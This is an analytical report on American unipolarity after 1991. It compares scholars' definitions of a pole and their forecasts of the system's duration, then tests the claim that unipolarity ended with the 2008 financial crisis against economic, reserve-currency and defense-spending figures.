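# How long American unipolarity lasted after 1991, and when it ended

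## What unipolarity means and when it began

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States lost its only rival of comparable power. Political scientists call the result unipolarity, an international system with one pole. A pole is a state strong enough to count as one of the top powers that shape the system. A system with two poles, like that of the Cold War, is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. For most of the 1990s, most scholars thought the American position would not last long, and a serious challenge to that view came only in 1999. Today scholars disagree about whether unipolarity has ended, and those who think it has date the end anywhere from the financial crisis of 2008 to China's rise in the following decade. Some of that dispute is about events, but a surprising amount is about how strong a state must be to count as a pole and which statistics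 to use to measure that strength.

### Poles, influence and hegemony

The usual definition of a pole goes back to Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who wrote *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth give it two parts in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (2009). A pole holds an especially large share of the resources that states use to achieve their ends, and it excels in every category of them: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces, and institutional competence. The second part excludes states that are strong in only some categories. Japan in 1980 had a large, rich economy, but the Dartmouth political scientist Lind calculates in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) that its military spending was only 6 percent of America's.

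Analysts identify poles by comparing states with one another and looking for a gap in the ranking, not by setting a fixed threshold of output or tanks. The gap is more obvious in some periods than in others. Ikenberry and colleagues report broad agreement that the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. The Cold War count was less clear-cut than it now looks, since analysts at the time debated whether the Soviet Union had all the capabilities a pole needs.

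The number of great powers matters to theorists because they think it changes how all states behave. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), held that a change in this number alters the structure of the system. By contrast, he classed even nuclear weapons as a change within the system, because states that had them still had to provide for their own security. With three or more poles, alliances shift and governments misjudge one another, while with two, each watches the other obsessively. With one, balance-of-power theory predicts that the other states will start balancing, which means arming or allying to check the strongest state. This is why so many scholars expected unipolarity to be brief. How long it lasts (its durability) is a separate question from how peaceful it is, since a distribution of power could in principle be both long-lived and violent.

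All of this concerns power as the resources a state has. Power as influence, meaning what a state can get others to do, is harder to measure and does not automatically follow from resources. Ikenberry and colleagues point out that a unipolar state might even have less influence than a superpower in a bipolar world. Middle-ranked powers had a strong reason to defer to Washington while the Soviet threat lasted, and less reason afterwards.

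Hegemony is a form of influence. It means leadership over other states' conduct and the rules they follow, and a state can have the most resources without having it. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) separates unipolarity from hegemony more sharply than most accounts do. In a unipolar system, other states remain legally equal and free to pursue their own policies, especially on matters they care about more than the strongest state does. If that state could control the external behavior of all the others, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system a hierarchy. An empire goes further and denies the other societies their standing as equal states.

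A failed occupation or a defiant ally is evidence that American influence had limits, but it does not lower the American share of the world's resources or raise anyone else's. Anyone who dates the end of unipolarity to such episodes must also show how they are connected to the distribution of power.

### Three bars for being a pole

Scholars who define poles by their resources still disagree about how much a state needs to qualify. The most demanding common standard is rough parity with the most powerful state of the period. Brooks and Wohlforth, also political scientists at Dartmouth, describe poles as "roughly comparable" states in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century* (2016). In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), they require at least three "roughly matched states at the top" for a system to be multipolar. By the same reasoning, a system is unipolar when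 no other state's share of capabilities is comparable to that of the most powerful state.

John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago sets a much less demanding standard. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, which Lind quotes, a great power needs enough military strength to "put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war" against the strongest state, but it does not have to win. Mearsheimer and Monteiro both use "great power" where others write "pole", so for them unipolarity means a system with only one great power. Elsewhere the two terms can differ in meaning. A state that can compete seriously with the strongest one is a great power even if it is much weaker, but it might not qualify as a pole under the parity standard.

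Monteiro's own standard requires a great power to be able to conduct sustained political and military operations, unaided, in at least one important region beyond its own, at a level similar to the most powerful state's. A country could be impossible to conquer and still fail this test.

In 2000, China spent about $25 billion on research and development, against $260 billion in the United States, according to Brooks and Wohlforth. Its leaders had begun to modernize a huge and antiquated army only in the previous decade. China was nowhere near parity with the United States, so the world had one pole by the first standard. China also could not sustain operations in a distant region on anything like the American scale. Monteiro classes it as a "major power", a state that can deter any attacker but cannot project force as the United States does, so his count is also one.

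By Mearsheimer's standard, there were arguably three great powers, which would make the world multipolar. China would have lost an all-out war with the United States but could arguably have put up a serious fight, and so could Russia. Brooks and Wohlforth also read Mearsheimer as holding that the world was already multipolar in 1991. The 2014 edition of *Tragedy* supports their reading. In its new last chapter, "Can China Rise Peacefully?", Mearsheimer counts both China and Russia as great powers, though he describes them as far weaker than the United States and unable to challenge it in any meaningful way.

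Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, now recognizes a unipolar moment from 1992 to 2016, with China becoming a great power by about 2017, according to a summary in the magazine India's World. This revises his earlier count, because on the new chronology China was not yet a great power in 2000. A definition alone does not settle the count, since someone still has to judge whether a given army could have put up a serious fight, and Mearsheimer's own judgment of the same decade changed over twelve years.

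In a 2023 reply to Brooks and Wohlforth on the Cato Institute's website, Joshua Shifrinson objects to the parity standard because historians have never treated poles as equals. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all counted as poles, although each was far weaker than the strongest state of its day. Even at its peak, the Soviet economy was less than half the size of the American one, so anyone who requires parity on every measure has to explain why the Cold War was bipolar. Lind makes the same objection and derives a lower threshold from the record of past great powers.

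Brooks and Wohlforth have complaints of their own about the alternatives. Mearsheimer's bar, as they read it, is so low that it cannot register anything that has happened since 1991. Monteiro's depends on what a government decides to build: China could have an economy five or ten times the size of the American one, and the world would remain unipolar as long as Beijing declined to buy a superpower's military. They also concede a fault in their own earlier definition, which never specified how far the American lead had to shrink before the "class by itself" description stopped applying. (Some scholars set the bar for unipolarity at more than half of all capabilities in the system. No state has ever had that much, so on this view there was never any unipolarity to end.)

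Monteiro says that definitions of this sort are more or less useful, rather than right or wrong. That seems correct, but the more a definition requires of a rival, the longer the rival takes to meet it and the longer unipolarity lasts. Two scholars can therefore agree on every fact about Chinese shipbuilding and still date the end of unipolarity decades apart.

### The usual measures

Most scholars begin with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. To compare countries, they convert currencies either at market exchange rates, which reflect what a country's output would fetch abroad, or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for differences in prices. Under PPP, a haircut in Chengdu counts for about as much as the same haircut in Chicago, so China's economy looks much larger than it does at market rates. The second standard measure is military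 spending. Some scholars also multiply GDP by GDP per person to capture size and wealth together. Advocates of this composite measure, including the political scientist Michael Beckley, argue that GDP alone overstates the power of poor, populous countries, which consume most of what they produce and have little left for power abroad.

The choice can drastically change the comparison. Ikenberry and colleagues collected the figures below for 2006 (2005 for the PPP shares). China's level is also calculated as a percentage of the American level.

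| Measure | United States | China | China as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world GDP, market rates | 27.5% | 5.5% | 20 |
| Share of world GDP, PPP | 22.5% | 9.7% | 43 |
| Military spending | $529 billion | $50 billion | 9 |
| GDP × GDP per person, market rates | – | – | 1 |

For dates within about a year of each other, China had more than two fifths of American economic power by PPP and about a hundredth by the composite measure. Neither figure is a mistake. PPP is a fair guide to what a government can buy at home, such as soldiers' labor, and Lind notes that market rates understate Chinese military spending for this reason. The composite measure gives heavy weight to wealth per head, on the theory that rich societies are also technically sophisticated.

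Military spending raises a different problem, because a government can choose to change how much it spends. Brooks and Wohlforth accept the point for the long run, but answer that what counts in a war is the stock of weapons and skills built up over many years of budgets, which a rival could not acquire immediately by doubling its spending.

The best-known attempt to measure national power with a single number is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It averages a state's share of the world total on six indicators: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The index has produced some embarrassing results. It showed the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, when, as Lind observes, the Soviet failure to keep up with new technology was speeding the country's decline. It also put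 China near parity with the United States in the 1980s and ranked India third in the world in 2007, far ahead of Germany, France and Britain.

The index gave this result because five of its six indicators count people, tonnage or energy, and none measures how advanced a country's technology is. A Soviet steel mill raised the score whether or not anyone needed the steel. Brooks and Wohlforth think such indexes helped scholars miss the approaching end of bipolarity, because the indexes left out the growing technical complexity of weapons and the advantages that a globalized economy gave the Soviet Union's rivals. This is a reason for caution about any claim that unipolarity ended in a particular year because one country overtook another on some measure.

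### The American position in the early 1990s and the starting date

The 1991 war over Kuwait was the clearest early evidence of American military strength. Iraq had the world's fifth-largest army and more than 3,000 Soviet-designed tanks, but American forces expelled that army from Kuwait and lost 148 people in combat. Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) attributes this result to the gap in technology and training. Long investment lay behind the result. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States spent more than three times as much on military research and development as all the countries of the European Union combined over the three decades to the mid-2000s. This spending gave it what Barry Posen of MIT later called command of the commons, meaning military control of the open sea, the air and space.

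Brooks and Wohlforth found that the US military lead around 2014 was larger than in any earlier period of modern history except 1991 to the early 2000s. The widest military lead on record therefore began in the early 1990s. The US economic lead was still growing then, because the economies of Japan and Western Europe slowed over the decade.

Unipolarity has three plausible starting dates. The first is the autumn of 1989, when Moscow let its client states in Eastern Europe choose their own governments. Monteiro dates the end of the Cold War to that autumn and reports that most scholars do the same. The second is the Gulf War of early 1991, the first large demonstration of what American forces could do without a superpower opposing them. The columnist Charles Krauthammer published an essay called "The Unipolar Moment" that winter, while the Soviet Union still existed. The third is the dissolution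 of the Soviet Union in December 1991.

If polarity is a count of states by their resources, the Soviet dissolution in December 1991 fits best as the starting date. In 1989 the Soviet Union changed its conduct and lost influence over Eastern Europe, but it kept its army, nuclear arsenal and territory for two more years. The Gulf War showed that American forces were better than Iraqi forces, but only the dissolution removed a pole from the system. Brooks and Wohlforth date the unipolar system from the dissolution, and Mearsheimer's new chronology starts the following month. Even Monteiro, who dates the end of the Cold War to 1989, calls the United States the sole great power only since the Soviet collapse.

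From here on, this report counts all durations from December 1991. Any single month is artificial, because Soviet power had been declining for years. But starting in 1989 would lengthen each duration by only about two years, which matters little when the proposed end dates are a decade or more apart.

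## How long scholars in the 1990s expected it to last

In 1999, Samuel Huntington thought unipolarity was already over, while the longest forecast from its first decade had it lasting until about 2040. Most forecasters agreed that the United States was far ahead of every other state, but they disagreed about how other states would react to that lead and whether they could do much about it.

### A "moment" of three or four decades

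The phrase "unipolar moment" sounds like a forecast of a short life, and scholars have often read it that way. Monteiro, for instance, cites it as an example of the common view in the 1990s that unipolarity would not last. The essay itself is more generous. Krauthammer (1990), in *The Unipolar Moment*, expected powers "coequal with the United States" to appear in "perhaps another generation or so", and added that this was still decades away. He also put numbers on the forecast. If Americans ran their own economy into the ground, the moment might last one decade, and otherwise three or four. Counting from 1990, that gives 2000 in the bad case and 2020 to 2030 in the normal one. ("A generation or so" is vaguer and could mean as early as 2015.)

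Krauthammer expected unipolarity to last until other powers equaled the United States, so he was using something like the parity standard. Applying Mearsheimer's lower standard to the same expectations would give an earlier end date.

Krauthammer was arguing against the declinists, led by the historian Paul Kennedy, who held that the United States was suffering from "imperial overstretch", meaning more commitments abroad than its economy could support. He replied that in 1990 the country spent 5.4 percent of its national product on defense, about half the share it had spent under President John F. Kennedy, and that the government planned to cut this to 4 percent by 1995. The American share of world output was also roughly what it had been all century, except just after the Second World War, when the other industrial economies were in ruins. He thought that if the economy did fail, it would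 be because of problems at home: low savings, poor schools, stagnant productivity, and voters who wanted ever higher living standards without paying for them.

Krauthammer also dismissed Germany and Japan, the two countries most often expected to become the next great power. Both were rich, but they avoided a prominent role when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. He concluded that wealth is necessary for great-power status but does not automatically produce it. He was more confident that Americans could afford to keep their position than that they would want to, and he devoted much of the essay to the revival of isolationism.

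In 1990, it was bold to forecast that American unipolarity would last three or four decades. Krauthammer later recalled in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* that most people took his original thesis for "wild optimism or simple American arrogance".

### Why balance-of-power theorists expected a short interlude

Forecasts of a short unipolar era came mainly from realists in the tradition of Waltz, who drew on European history since about 1500. Charles V of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler each tried to dominate the continent, and each time other states armed or allied until they stopped him. These realists reasoned that if unbalanced power always provokes this reaction, American power should provoke it too.

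The political scientist Christopher Layne was the first to apply this reasoning to unipolarity at length. In his 1993 article "The Unipolar Illusion", he predicted that American dominance would itself stimulate the rise of new great powers and that multipolarity would return between 2000 and 2010. He gave about the same timing in *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing* (1997), where he gave the American strategy of staying ahead of all rivals "perhaps another decade", and not much longer, because he thought new great powers would by then have made it too expensive and too risky. He also thought that allies and enemies were losing faith in the American promise to protect other countries with nuclear weapons.

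Waltz's first forecast is harder to classify because he predicted the arrival of multipolarity but did not yet regard the world as unipolar. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, Waltz (1993) named three candidates for great-power rank: Japan, China, and either Germany or a West European state. He thought they might reach it within ten to twenty years, between 2003 and 2013, and that the United States would lead economically and militarily "for some years to come". Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Monteiro's book, point out that Waltz was still describing a bipolar system that had survived "in an altered state".

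By 2000 Waltz had accepted that the Soviet collapse made the system unipolar, and he called unipolarity the "least durable" of all configurations. One reason was that the strongest state takes on too many tasks beyond its borders and weakens itself. For this he cited Ted Robert Gurr, who had examined 336 political systems and blamed imperial decay mainly on the misuse of concentrated power. The other reason was that weaker states fear the strongest state even when it acts with restraint. They cannot be sure how it will act later, so they have a reason to build up their own strength or find allies.

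This left Waltz with something to explain, because nine years had passed and nobody had balanced the United States in any serious way. His answer was that the materials were missing. The coalitions that defeated Napoleon, and those that won the two world wars, all broke up after victory, but each time enough great powers were left standing to form a new balance quickly. In 1991 there were none. A new balance would have to wait until some state grew into the role, and Waltz went through the possibilities:

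- The European Union had the people, money and technology, but its members had to agree before it could act, so it would count for little unless Germany lost patience and led a coalition.
- Japan was the closest at the time. It had the second- or third-largest defense budget in the world and could make the most advanced weapons. Waltz thought it would eventually acquire nuclear weapons as well, because a country with a great power's economy that declines to become a great power is a "structural anomaly", and such choices are hard to sustain.
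- China had the greater long-term potential. Waltz thought that its economy could grow by 7 to 9 percent a year for another decade or more, a rate that doubles output every eight to ten years.
- Russia might return in a more distant future.

Waltz said his theory could not predict when unipolarity would end. It describes the pressures on governments, but a government may respond slowly, or may ignore the pressure and suffer the consequences. His hints about timing in 2000 were therefore vaguer than his 1993 estimate. He wrote that the new balance was "emerging slowly" by the standards of the day but would come "in the blink of an eye" by those of history, and that keeping the world unipolar would exceed American resources "in the not very long run".

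Waltz's forecast that a balance of power would return is hard to disprove because it has no deadline. But he also called unipolarity "least durable", which implies that it would not last as long as bipolarity. Bipolarity lasted a little over forty years, from the late 1940s to 1991, so by that standard unipolarity should end by the early 2030s.

### Huntington's "uni-multipolar" world

The Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington made the shortest forecast, because he thought unipolarity had already ended when he wrote. In "The Lonely Superpower", a 1999 article in Foreign Affairs, he described a "uni-multipolar" system with one superpower and several major powers. He expected this system to last one or two decades, which implies that the world would become fully multipolar between 2009 and 2019.

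Huntington reached this result with a new definition. He defined a unipolar system as one with a single superpower and no other significant major powers. The superpower can settle important international issues alone, and no combination of other states can prevent it. The United States could not do this in 1999.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, complained that Huntington had replaced Krauthammer's test for unipolarity, whether any other state was in the same class as the United States, with a stricter one, whether Washington could get its way without help. They argued that no leading state in modern history could have passed the stricter test. They also noticed that the public had moved toward Huntington's view. More than 40 percent of Americans had come to see their country as merely one of several leading powers, and that share had been rising for years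 while the American lead was growing.

The complaint is fair for only one of Huntington's two claims. When he said unipolarity was already over, he was treating power as influence, while the distribution of resources in the 1990s was moving in America's favor. He also predicted a fully multipolar system within two decades. That would require other states to grow stronger, so this prediction belongs with the forecasts of Layne and Waltz.

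### Wohlforth's argument that it would last

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, was the first to directly challenge the expectation that unipolarity would be brief. He and Brooks restated the case three years later with more figures. Their argument has several steps, each of which rules out one way unipolarity might end.

The argument that unipolarity would last begins with the size and especially the breadth of the American lead. Earlier leading states were strong either on land or at sea and in trade, and a rival always matched them in some area. Britain was the leading naval and commercial power in the nineteenth century, but France and Russia both outspent it and had more men under arms. The United States was far ahead in wealth and at sea in the early Cold War, but the Soviet Union was better placed to seize territory in Europe and Asia. After 1991 the United States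 led in all these areas at once. Brooks and Wohlforth calculated that by 2002 it was about to spend more on defense than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, and that its economy was twice the size of Japan's, the next largest. The defense budget took only 3.5 percent of GDP. Even Paul Kennedy, the leading theorist of overstretch, marveled that a country could be the only superpower "on the cheap".

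Wohlforth broke with Waltz over how other states respond as the leading state grows more powerful. In the standard theory, they work harder to check it. Wohlforth proposed that this holds only up to a threshold, beyond which a counterbalance becomes "prohibitively costly", as Layne quotes him. A state that tried would spend enormous sums, draw the hostility of the world's strongest country and still be far behind, so further increases in American power discourage balancing.

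Geography would hinder any state that tried to challenge the United States anyway. The United States has oceans on two sides and weak, friendly neighbors on the others, so its strength does not immediately threaten anyone's territory. The main potential challengers, China, Russia, Japan and Germany, are close to one another or to other capable states. If China built a military large enough to challenge the United States, its neighbors would feel threatened long before Americans did and would probably arm against China. A challenger would therefore have to overcome resistance in its own region first, and Washington could help the neighbors or mobilize more of its own resources.

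Several states could try to counter American power together, but an alliance is less effective than a single state because its members have to agree on a plan, divide the costs and coordinate their forces. The famous coalitions of the past are weak precedents. They formed against states in the middle of a continent that threatened to take their neighbors' land, and they acted before the threatening state had won. Brooks and Wohlforth knew of no case in which lesser states had joined to bring down an established hegemon. Some of the countries that would have to join against the United States had also been its allies for decades and would lose the benefits of those alliances.

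Some evidence supported this part of the argument. Military spending by most major powers had been falling relative to GDP since 1995. The "strategic partnership" between Russia and China, the most prominent candidate for a balancing alliance, consisted largely of Russian sales of old Soviet weapon designs. It did not stop Vladimir Putin from moving closer to Washington after the September 2001 terrorist attacks.

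The remaining possibility was that a country would grow rich and large enough to be a pole, whether or not it set out to check anyone. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that the United States was both big and rich, while every potential challenger was only one or the other. China and India would need at least a generation to become rich, and the rich countries, with their falling birth rates, would not become big soon. Even if China's GDP caught up, they expected large gaps in technology and military power to remain. Half of China's workers were still in farming, and American spending on technological development in the 1990s had been more than 20 times China's. They added that China's own intelligence agency expected the country to have only a third to a half of American capabilities in 2020.

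Wohlforth's case that other states would not deliberately balance against the United States is much stronger than his case that they would not catch up through economic growth. An overwhelming military lead discourages them from forming an alliance or starting an arms race, but not from building factories and universities, which governments want for their own sake. "At least a generation" is also a fairly short time for a structure that was supposed to be durable, since a generation counted from 2002 ends in the late 2020s.

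In a sentence that Monteiro quotes, Wohlforth wrote that "for many decades" no state was likely to be able to challenge the United States in any of the basic elements of power. He thought unipolarity could last as long as bipolarity had, a little over forty years, if Washington managed its position well. That would put its end in the early or mid-2030s. Wohlforth was not quite alone in making such a long forecast. Late in the 1990s, the Australian scholar Coral Bell predicted in *American Ascendancy*, published in The National Interest, that unipolarity would last "at least another four decades or so", or until about 2040, and possibly much longer if Washington chose its strategies well.

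### Whether American activity preserves the lead or destroys it

Wohlforth thought the main danger to unipolarity was that the United States would fail to stay involved in the world. He argued that American alliances and troops keep local quarrels from turning into arms races among the other major powers. If the Americans went home, states such as Germany and Japan would have to provide for their own security. Brooks and Wohlforth later wrote that the European Union would clearly become a pole if it built serious armed forces and controlled them as a single state does. They thought this was unlikely for a very long time, if ever, because its members would have to give up so much sovereignty.

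Waltz believed nearly the opposite about American involvement. The United States was keeping 100,000 troops in Europe and another 100,000 in East Asia, and was extending NATO eastward. Waltz saw these policies as attempts to freeze history, and thought they would speed up the reaction they were meant to prevent, for instance by pushing Russia toward China. Layne therefore recommended "offshore balancing", a strategy of restraint in which the United States would leave other powers to do more of the balancing in their own regions.

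The two sides were closer on the long run than their language suggests. Waltz read Wohlforth as agreeing that a balance of power would eventually return, but only after a long delay, and Waltz himself had no theory of the delay. Much of the quarrel was therefore about how long the delay would be.

### Monteiro's conditions

In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro argued that unipolarity can last in a world with nuclear weapons, but that whether it does depends on the strategy of the strongest state. He did not give a date for its end.

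The argument starts from why states balance. In the cases from European history, a state that fell far behind the strongest power risked conquest, so it had to arm or find allies. A nuclear arsenal removes most of that risk, because no one can conquer a country that can destroy the attacker's cities. Monteiro assumes that states seek security rather than as much power as they can get. On that assumption, a state with a nuclear deterrent and decent prospects for economic growth has what it needs.

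China already had a nuclear deterrent, and its prospects for growth depended partly on Washington. Monteiro argued that if the United States accommodated China's economic growth and did not try to extend its military dominance in East Asia, Beijing would have little reason to pay for a superpower's armed forces, even if it had a superpower's economy. If Washington tried to hold back that growth, China would have a reason to turn its wealth into military power, and unipolarity would end. For unipolarity to last, the United States would also have to stay militarily engaged in the world. Monteiro expected this to involve it in frequent wars, so a long unipolar era would not be peaceful.

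Waltz had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about nuclear weapons. He saw them as part of the equipment of a great power, while Monteiro saw them as a reason not to buy the rest of that equipment. Waltz took China's few long-range missiles as a sign that it could easily reach nuclear parity with the United States, and he expected Japan to want nuclear weapons of its own on the way to becoming a great power.

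Michael Beckley, reviewing Monteiro's book in the Wohlforth and colleagues roundtable, doubted both of its assumptions about China. He argued that if nuclear weapons rule out a major war, a government may feel safer starting a small conventional one, and he cited evidence that Chinese leaders reason this way. He also denied that China was satisfied with existing arrangements. Its leaders wanted control of Taiwan and of disputed territory, and they objected to the ring of American alliances along the coast. Monteiro had emphasized that Chinese defense spending stayed at about 2 percent of GDP, but the economy had grown so quickly that the defense budget still rose by 170 percent in a decade. The United States had also pushed the European powers out of its hemisphere in the late nineteenth century while spending 1 percent of GDP on defense.

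Monteiro could reply that China can grow stronger in its own region without ending unipolarity, since his standard for a great power requires sustained operations in distant regions. Beckley's answer was that a country that dominated Asia would find it much easier to project power elsewhere. The objection about Chinese aims is harder to answer, because the forecast holds only if China can accept the American position in East Asia, and the dispute over Taiwan alone makes that doubtful.

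### Layne's correction

In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne looked back at the forecasts he and Waltz had made in the early 1990s that multipolarity would quickly return. "Obviously, these predictions were wrong," he wrote in a footnote, and gave three reasons for the error.

He admitted that he and Waltz had overlooked that second-rank powers are drawn toward the United States as well as pushed to balance against it. They had also missed that Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems that would keep them from balancing, so no country could replace the Soviet Union. Finally, they had not understood that it is harder to balance against an existing hegemon than a rising one. With this last admission he conceded much of the case for durability, since Brooks and Wohlforth had made the same point in 2002.

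Layne maintained that the theory's reasoning had been right and only its timing wrong, and that China's rise might gradually be fulfilling the prediction. He argued that other states always have strong incentives to offset a dominant power, even one that does not threaten their survival. In his view, states could work toward a new distribution of power for years before it appeared, so critics were wrong to conclude that nobody was balancing just because they saw no new great powers or military alliances against the United States. He argued that China was closing the economic and technological gap first and leaving arms for later, which he called "economic prebalancing". Some American allies, he said, did not fear an American attack but were building up their forces so that they could run an independent foreign policy, which he called "leash-slipping".

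Wider definitions make balancing easier to find, because every country tries to grow its economy and most would like more freedom of action. Neither leash-slipping nor prebalancing ends unipolarity until it produces a state strong enough to count as a pole, and in 2006 Layne offered no new estimate of when that would happen. By 2012 he believed that unipolarity had ended with the financial crisis of 2008.

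### The forecasts side by side

The end dates below are counted from publication, except Wohlforth's, which is calculated by adding the length of bipolarity to the starting date of December 1991. Where an author gave no date, the table shows the closest equivalent.

| Author | Year | What decides how long unipolarity lasts | Implied end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krauthammer | 1990 | The health of the American economy, and whether Americans want the role | 2020–2030, or about 2000 if the economy fails |
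| Layne | 1993 | American dominance stimulates new great powers | 2000–2010 |
| Waltz | 1993 | Japan, China and a European power rise to balance the United States | 2003–2013 for the new great powers |
| Layne | 1997 | New great powers make the American strategy too costly | About 2007, or soon after |
| Huntington | 1999 | The superpower can no longer settle issues alone; major powers then rise | Already over; full multipolarity 2009–2019 |
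| Wohlforth | 1999 | The lead is too large and broad to balance, and geography protects it, unless the US withdraws | Early to middle 2030s |
| Bell | Late 1990s | Washington's choice of strategies | About 2040 or later |
| Waltz | 2000 | Overextension, and other states' fear of unbalanced power | None; "in the not very long run" |
| Layne | 2006 | China's rise, prebalancing and leash-slipping | None; still coming |
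| Monteiro | 2014 | Nuclear weapons, and whether the US accommodates China's growth | None; could last indefinitely if it does |

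## Dating the end to the 2008 financial crisis

If unipolarity began in December 1991 and ended in September 2008, it lasted almost 17 years. Layne made the best-known argument for this end date in "This Time It's Real", a 2012 article in International Studies Quarterly. He argued that the world was no longer unipolar and that the American ascendancy that began in 1945 was quickly winding down. He had forecast in 1993 that multipolarity would return by 2010 and admitted in 2006 that he had been wrong, but if his 2012 argument is correct, the original forecast was close.

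The crisis began in the American housing market. Banks in the United States and Europe had bought securities whose value depended on American mortgages, and when house prices fell, nobody knew which banks could survive the losses. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and lending between banks nearly stopped. The rich countries went into their worst recession since the 1930s, while China's economy slowed but kept growing.

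### Layne's argument

Layne argued that the crisis drew attention to a shift of wealth and power from West to East that was already under way, with China as the main beneficiary. He also argued that it weakened the economy and the public finances that pay for American military power.

The second part of the argument depends on the dollar. Central banks hold reserves of foreign currency to pay for imports or support their own currency in an emergency, and they keep most of these reserves in dollars, largely as US government bonds. This steady demand lets Washington borrow cheaply. Layne feared that the cost of the crisis, on top of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, would add so much debt that foreign lenders would begin to doubt the dollar's value. Washington would then have to pay more to borrow or borrow less, and either would leave less money for its armed forces.

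Several forecasts follow from this, and enough time has passed to check them:

- Doubts about the dollar would grow, and it might lose its place as the main reserve currency.
- Debt would force Washington to cut defense spending and scale back its commitments abroad.
- China and other rising powers would then be able to close the military gap.
- China would soon have the world's largest economy.

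All of these were still in the future in 2012, which weakens the argument that unipolarity was already over. A state is a pole only if it already has the strength of one. In 2006, China's economy was a fifth the size of America's at market exchange rates, and no recession could have brought the two to rough parity by 2008. Mearsheimer's lower standard does not clearly date the end to 2008 either, since his latest chronology has unipolarity lasting until 2016.

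### Who said "ended" and who said "weakening"

Most of the other writers cited for the 2008 date made a weaker claim than Layne. Roger Altman, an investment banker and former deputy Treasury secretary, wrote in Foreign Affairs at the start of 2009 that the crash was a major geopolitical setback for the United States and Europe. He thought that for some years they would lack the money and economic credibility to play their usual role. He expected China, which had almost $2 trillion in foreign exchange reserves, to gain ground. But he also expected the West to repair the damage eventually, and he described the shift away from unipolarity as still under way.

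The National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range forecasts for the US government, published *Global Trends 2025* two months after Lehman failed. In a news release, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2008) summarized the forecast for 2025 as a "still-preeminent U.S." in a multipolar system that also included China and India. The executive summary, republished by the Atlantic Council, said the United States would probably remain the most powerful single country, but with a smaller lead, even in military strength. Some newspapers reported the forecast as if unipolarity had already ended. South Africa's Mail & Guardian wrote that, according to the council, the unipolar moment "has now passed".

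The forecast was still a large change from the council's previous report, which in 2004 had projected "continued U.S. dominance" through 2020 (KPBS, *Analysts*, 2008). Edelman (2010), in *Understanding America's Contested Primacy*, called the new conclusion "a striking departure". The crash explains little of this change, because the analysts were already finishing their report when the crisis broke out. Their summary mentioned it only as "recent financial volatility" that might speed up trends they had already identified.

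The council did declare unipolarity over in its next edition, *Global Trends 2030*. ODNI (2012) announced in the headline of its release that the United States would be "first among equals" but that "the 'unipolar moment' is over". The council attributed the change to the rapid rise of other countries rather than to the crisis, and thought it unlikely that any other country would replace the United States by 2030.

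In *The Weakening of the Unipolar Configuration*, the Chinese scholar Yan (2012) did not treat 2008 as the end of unipolarity. He wrote that American dominance "has been weakened since the financial crisis" but that the United States was still the only superpower. He expected the system to become bipolar within about ten years, because China and the United States were both pulling away from all other countries. His two tests gave different results. Economically, the world was moving toward two poles. In what he called strategic relations, Washington had just improved its ties with France, Germany, India and Japan, and Yan thought China could not make the system bipolar without a formal alliance with Russia.

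Yan's economic forecast is also shaky. He put China's 2011 GDP at half of America's and wrote that the gap would close within a decade if China grew by 8.5 percent a year and the United States by less than 3.8 percent. With American growth just under 3.8 percent, China would have reached only about 78 percent of the American level after ten years. Closing the gap in that time would have required American growth of about 1 percent.

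### The economy, the dollar and the defense budget since 2007

If Layne's argument is right, the United States should have lost ground after 2007 and not recovered it. The GDP figures below come from the World Bank, the figures for reserves from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the figures for military spending from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Measure | 2007 | In between | Latest |
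|---|---|---|---|
| US share of world GDP, market rates | about 25% | about 21% (2011) | about 26% (2024) |
| Dollar's share of foreign exchange reserves | about 64% | 62.7% (2017) | 56.7% (mid-2026) |
| US share of world military spending | 45% | 36% (2015) | 37% (2024) |

The American share of world GDP fell by about four percentage points between 2007 and 2011, so Layne was writing close to its lowest point. The share then recovered completely. Exchange rates exaggerate both the fall and the recovery, because the dollar was weak in 2011 and strong in 2024. At purchasing power parity, the American share has declined fairly steadily, to about 15 percent. China's economy passed that of the United States by this measure in the mid-2010s, as Layne expected, but at market rates it was still less than two thirds as large in 2024.

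The United States can keep its share of world GDP and still lose some of its lead over the next state. China's share at market exchange rates has nearly tripled since 2007, while the American share is about the same, so the shares that fell were those of other countries, above all Japan and the members of the European Union. This differs somewhat from the decline that Layne described, because the crisis and its aftermath did more lasting damage to the countries that he and Waltz had once expected to become the new poles than to the United States.

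The dollar's share of global reserves has fallen, but the timing does not fit an end in 2008. ProPakistani's *US Dollar’s Share of Global Reserves Falls to 30-Year Low* (2026) puts the share at nearly 71 percent in 2001. It fell about seven points in the six years before the crisis and only about one in the decade after it, to the 62.7 percent that the trading site Action Forex gives for the end of 2017. Most of the decline since the crisis came after 2017, and EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026) reports a share of 56.7 percent for the second quarter of 2026. The National Intelligence Council's forecast that the dollar would be only "first among equals" by 2025 was right about the direction but too pessimistic, since central banks still hold more dollars than all other currencies combined.

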